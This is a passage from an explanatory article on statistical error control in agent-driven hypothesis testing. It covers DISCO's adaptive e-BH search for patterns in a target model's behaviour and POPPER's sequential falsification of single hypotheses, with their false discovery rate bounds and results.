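2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, the system fixes the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the difference before it writes any queries.
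3. A separate model writes a batch of queries. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier queries, but no answers.
4. The target model answers, and the system calculates a p-value, converts it and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running e-value.
5. The system freezes a hypothesis, so that it gets no more queries, once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. It also abandons a hypothesis whose e-value falls below 0.99.
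6. When the budget runs out, the system applies e-BH to all the hypotheses, including those it froze or abandoned.

Freezing saves queries for hypotheses that are still uncertain. More unusually, the number of hypotheses can depend on what the search finds. Ordinary e-BH needs a fixed maximum number of hypotheses, K, which is 30 for a budget of 900 queries in batches of 30. If the agent then returns to promising ideas and tests only 15 hypotheses, the thresholds are twice as high as they would be with K = 15.

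The tester can't set K by counting the hypotheses at the end. Suppose all of them are false and the target is 10%. The first test has a 10% chance of giving an e-value of 10, and otherwise gives 0. If it gives 10, the tester stops, sets K to 1 and reports the hypothesis. Otherwise, the tester tries a second hypothesis, which has a 5% chance of an e-value of 20, enough to report it with K = 2. The chance of a false report is 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%. This exceeds the target even though both e-values are valid, because the tester keeps K at 1 only when the first false hypothesis has a high e-value.

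To prevent this, DISCO gives the selector only the wording of each earlier hypothesis, its number of rounds, and whether its e-value was below 0.99, from 0.99 up to 50, or at least 50. The selector never receives the target's answers. It can't distinguish a false hypothesis with an e-value of 40 from one with an e-value of 2, so it can't stop early because of the higher value. Given the category, the exact e-value is independent of the number of hypotheses.

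The selector does learn when a hypothesis reaches 50, so the proof covers that case separately. In the simplest version, with only two categories, the bound is

FDR ≤ α × A + K × H

Here A is the largest average e-value, after any permitted number of rounds, for a false hypothesis that has stayed below the freezing level. A is at most 1, because leaving out the cases that reach the freezing level lowers the average. H is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches that level, and K is the maximum number of hypotheses.

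Simulation gives both A and H. With κ = 0.5, a freezing level of 200, at most three rounds and 30 hypotheses, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so e-BH with a 5% target guarantees a false discovery rate of at most 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a freezing level of 50, H rises to 0.0026 and the guaranteed limit rises to about 12%. The tester can compensate by setting a stricter target. More detailed categories also weaken the bound, because a false hypothesis in the highest category below the freezing level can have an average e-value well above 1.

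In their experiments, Madras and colleagues used another version of the bound, which they calculated after each run from the number of hypotheses and rounds that run used. This version keeps the FDR within 10% provided that no false hypothesis reached an e-value of 50. The chance that one did was at most about 4% per run for text and 2% for images. When those runs are included, the FDR is guaranteed to stay within about 14% for text and 12% for images, rather than the nominal 10%.

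The measured rates were much lower, averaging 1% or less. The table compares the number of true discoveries per run with that of three other methods given the same total number of queries.

| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Search in rounds, fixed maximum K | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Search in rounds, report any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 |

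DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the similar search with a fixed maximum. The adaptive count may not explain all of this gain, because DISCO's proof also allows boosting, while the proof for the fixed maximum covers only unboosted e-values. In the handedness task, DISCO found 13.2 patterns and the fixed-maximum search found 8.2, but in the symmetry task each found about one.

The last method in the table limits the error rate of each hypothesis but not the FDR. Its measured FDR was still only 1%, so the structured search may account for much of the improvement over the five original methods. However, in a simulation where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded the FDR limit, while DISCO did not.

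In about half of the DISCO runs, the selector had access to exact e-values and summaries of the answers. This is safe with the bound calculated after the run, but that bound becomes very loose if an unfrozen hypothesis ends with a large e-value. The extra information did not help overall. These runs made 5.3 true discoveries on text tasks, compared with 8.9 when the selector received only rough categories, and the two versions did about equally well on images.

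All these guarantees assume that the target model stays the same throughout the search and that its answers don't depend on earlier queries. They also don't protect against a biased judge, such as one that mislabels some left hands as right hands.

### POPPER and single hypotheses

E-values can also combine different kinds of evidence about one hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tries to refute the null hypothesis. One agent works out what should follow if the null hypothesis were true and designs a test of that implication. A second agent runs the test on existing data and returns a p-value. The system converts the p-values to e-values and multiplies them until the product reaches 1/α or the system reaches a limit on the number of tests.

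One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. At a 10% error level, the product has to reach 10.

| Test | p-value | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Is the gene active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | not completed | – |
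| Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final value is well above 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. This value matches the conversion formula with κ = 0.5 if we assign the failed third test a p-value of 1, which halves the running total.

As in DISCO, the first agent has restricted information. It sees the earlier p-values and the datasets' names and columns, but not the data it hasn't used yet. This prevents it from choosing a test based on a result it already knows.

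Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on shuffled data, where accepting any hypothesis is an error. With the limit on the error rate set at 10%, the error rates on three benchmarks were 8.2%, 8.5% and 10.3%. They were 17–31% when the p-values were instead combined with Fisher's method, an older technique that assumes the tests are independent and their number is fixed in advance. On real data, POPPER accepted 58–64% of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true.

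The guarantee depends on the tests being relevant. Even if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, the gene could be active in the same tissues for another reason, and a test for that activity would then count as evidence for a false claim. POPPER has a language model check each proposed test for relevance. Without this check, the error rates on the two gene benchmarks rose to 30% and 34%. The error rate also depends on the quality of the model. With the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 78% on the interleukin-2 benchmark, although the statistical rule was the same.

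Madras and colleagues don't use such indirect tests, because for most claims about a model's behaviour, rejecting a narrower null hypothesis doesn't support the broader claim. For example, a model could write shorter English recipes for beef stew but not for stews in general. Rejecting the null hypothesis for beef stew would then not support the claim about all stews, for which the null hypothesis is true. A tester therefore has to sample from the whole category that the claim describes.

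POPPER also limits the error rate for only one hypothesis at a time, so if someone uses it on many hypotheses and few are true, a large share of those it accepts can be false. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work, but e-BH could provide it, since POPPER already produces an e-value for each hypothesis. e-BH would be much stricter than testing each hypothesis separately. With 100 hypotheses and a target FDR of 10%, the e-value of 30.78 for ZAP70 would be high enough only if at least 32 other hypotheses had e-values about as high.
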